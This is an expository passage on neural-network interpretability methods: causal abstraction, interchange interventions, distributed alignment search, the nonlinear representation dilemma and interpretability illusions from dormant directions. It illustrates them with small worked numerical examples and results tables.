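Constituent surgery presupposes that the activations are a sum of filler-role parts. A more general approach asks only that the symbolic model be a procedure with intermediate steps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple procedure correctly describes a more complicated system. Both are treated as causal models, in which each variable's value depends on earlier ones. An alignment says which part of the network corresponds to each variable of the procedure. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if the following two routes always give the same result:

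- change part of the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the procedure's terms
- translate the change into the procedure's terms first, then run the procedure

To test whether a network uses the structure, researchers run interchange interventions. They run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy part of the source run's activations into the base run, and let the base run finish. They make the same swap in the symbolic procedure by copying the corresponding variable's value from source to base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output.

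Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a procedure that computes "P and Q". The network represents true and false as 1 and 0, rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and answers "true" if the resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8.

| Input | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P false, Q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| P true, Q true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

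If the first row is the base and the second the source, copying P should give "true and true", so the expected output is "true". Copying the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The outputs differ because each hidden unit holds a mixture of P and Q. If the researcher rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the hidden vector becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true".

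### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Freeze the network, choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each symbolic variable may occupy.
2. Start with some rotation of that layer's activation space.
3. For many combinations of base and source inputs, rotate the vectors, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
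4. Compare the outputs with those that the symbolic procedure predicts after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks that receive two pairs of objects and output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural procedure has two intermediate variables, one for the equality of each pair.

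| Symbolic model | Best learned rotation, first layer | Best search over groups of neurons, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Equality of the first pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is about 0.50. The network therefore seems to compute in its first layer whether each pair is equal, and the information is spread across neurons, so a search for dedicated groups of neurons would miss it. By the third layer, the score for both pairs fell to about 0.50, as expected if that layer keeps only the final answer and no longer has two separate variables to swap. The scores may be somewhat too high because they come from the examples used to learn the rotation and from the best of three runs.

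A perfect score can still be misleading. In the second experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as *taxi* and *car*. Swapping 256 dimensions in layer 9 had exactly the same effect as swapping the value of a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But a further rotation split those dimensions into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The dimensions encoded the two words themselves, and the rest of BERT could work out their relation after the swap. In the equality networks, the same test for the first object's identity inside the equality variable had near-chance accuracy.

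### Training for interventions and fitting activations

DAS and constituent surgery can both support the claim that a network uses a structure, but successful surgery is stronger evidence. DAS adjusts its rotation until the interventions work. Constituent surgery uses the fillers, roles and W that DISCOVER fits to the activations alone, without any reward for changing the output correctly, so the edits could have failed even if the fit was good. McCoy and colleagues emphasise this difference.

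The toy data set shows what training for interventions can miss. Suppose a decoder recovers the two letters' numbers with the earlier formulas, (h₁ − h₂)/2 − 1 and h₂ + 1, and prints the nearer of A and C for each. The intervention should replace the first letter of the base list with the first letter of the source list. In four of the 16 combinations of base and source, swapping the first unit leaves the first number at exactly 2, halfway between A and C, so the letter is undetermined. Turning the swapped direction clockwise by 10 degrees gives the right output in all 16.

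With CA as the base and AC as the source, that swap produces the vector (5.72, 0.40). The decoder reads 1.66 and 1.40, rounds both to A and prints AA, as the symbolic model predicts. But the network's own vector for AA is (4, 0), which the TPR edit produces exactly. The intervention accuracy is perfect even though the rotation has not recovered the code. No rotation could recover it, because the directions for the two letters, (2, 0) and (1, 1), are not at right angles, and a rotation can only separate directions that are. Geiger and colleagues' general definition allows any invertible map, including a linear one that would make the swap exact, but their experiments use rotations.

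DAS can find a variable that occupies very little of the activation space, which a fit that minimises squared error might neglect. It also suits variables that do not appear in the input, such as whether two objects are equal. Because DAS searches for any rotation that works, its failure is more informative than that of constituent surgery, which may fail because the role scheme or the fitted parts are wrong.

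To check how much DAS can achieve by itself, Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They regard this as confirmation that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, but the rise also shows that a large enough random network contains directions that can steer the output. Any DAS result should therefore be reported alongside the result of the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

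### Maps that can align anything

An unrestricted map has far more freedom than a rotation to find accidental alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such maps can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different hidden vectors, and each possible output must be reachable from some hidden vector. The network and the algorithm must also give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

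The toy network shows how this can happen. It stores two letters separately, but a rival symbolic model might store the second letter and whether the letters match. A lookup table can translate every activation vector into the rival's terms:

| List | Activation vector | Do the letters match? | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (4, 0) | Yes | A |
| AC | (6, 2) | No | C |
| CA | (8, 0) | No | A |
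| CC | (10, 2) | Yes | C |

With AA as the base and AC as the source, copying the source's answer to "do the letters match?" into the base gives "no" with second letter A. The lookup table translates this back into (8, 0), so the network prints CA, as the rival model predicts. Every other swap also matches the rival model's prediction. The table has done the computation that the network would do under the rival model.

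A linear map cannot do this. With AA as the base, copying "no" from either AC or CA must change the first letter to C, so each swap must raise that letter's number by more than 1. The difference between CC and AA is the sum of the AC–AA and CA–AA differences, so under a linear map, swapping from CC would raise the number by more than 2 and also produce a C. But CC's letters match, so the first letter should stay A.

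Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. In the equality task, the first layer no longer stood out as the easiest to align once the maps were powerful enough.

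Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear. But they point out that this restriction assumes networks store information linearly, so analysts who use it may miss structure that is stored nonlinearly. Without the restriction, analysts have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

One reply is that the restriction excludes little at present. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, researchers have found nonlinear codes in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, and the lack of examples in language models is weaker evidence than it seems because most searches have looked for linear codes. The paper treats the matter as a question about which operations on a network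 may count as evidence that it implements a procedure, a question that an account of causal abstraction has to answer anyway.

Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for perfect accuracy. This suggests another way to use nonlinear maps. An analyst could report how complex a map is required to align the trained network and compare that with the complexity required for an untrained copy. A much simpler map for the trained network would indicate that training had made the variable easier to access, even though a complex enough map can align either network.

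Constituent surgery restricts the map because every edit only adds and subtracts fixed vectors. The role scheme could still allow too much freedom. With Wickelroles, for example, changing the second letter of a two-letter list also changes the first letter's role. Every such edit replaces the whole list, so its success adds no evidence beyond what the rebuilt vectors already gave.

### Dormant directions

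Even a linear swap can succeed for the wrong reason. A learned direction can combine two components, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but stays constant in normal use. The swap uses the first component to activate the second, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to subspace interventions in 2023, and it has become one of the main criticisms of DAS.

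Suppose a network has to repeat a single letter and has three units:

| Unit | Value for A | Value for C | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | None |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Strong |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Normal |

The decoder adds the third unit to four times the second, and prints A if the total is positive and C if it is negative. In normal use only the third unit matters, because the second is always 0.

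Let A be the base, C the source, and the swapped direction an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The two inputs differ along this direction because unit 1 differs. Copying the source's value subtracts 1 from both units, turning (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1). The total is 1 − 4 = −3, and the decoder prints C. This is the output the symbolic model predicts, but the intervention produces it through unit 2, which plays no part when the network processes a letter normally. Swapping either unit alone would not have changed the output.

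Wu and colleagues replied that the criterion for calling such a result an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out explanations that are intuitively correct. In the toy network, swapping along an equal mixture of units 1 and 3 turns (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1), the network's real vector for C. Half of this direction lies in a unit that nothing reads, but the swap still reproduces the normal difference between the letters. An inactive component therefore doesn't prove that an alignment is wrong. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its interventions.

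An analyst can check for the harmful case by testing whether the edited vectors resemble those that the network produces on real inputs. The vector (0, −1, 1) fails this test because the second unit is never −1. Splitting the learned direction into its components and swapping each separately also helps. Edits from a fitted TPR are less prone to the problem. If a unit is always 0 in the activations, an accurate fit gives A and C the same value for that unit, so subtracting one part and adding the other does not change it.
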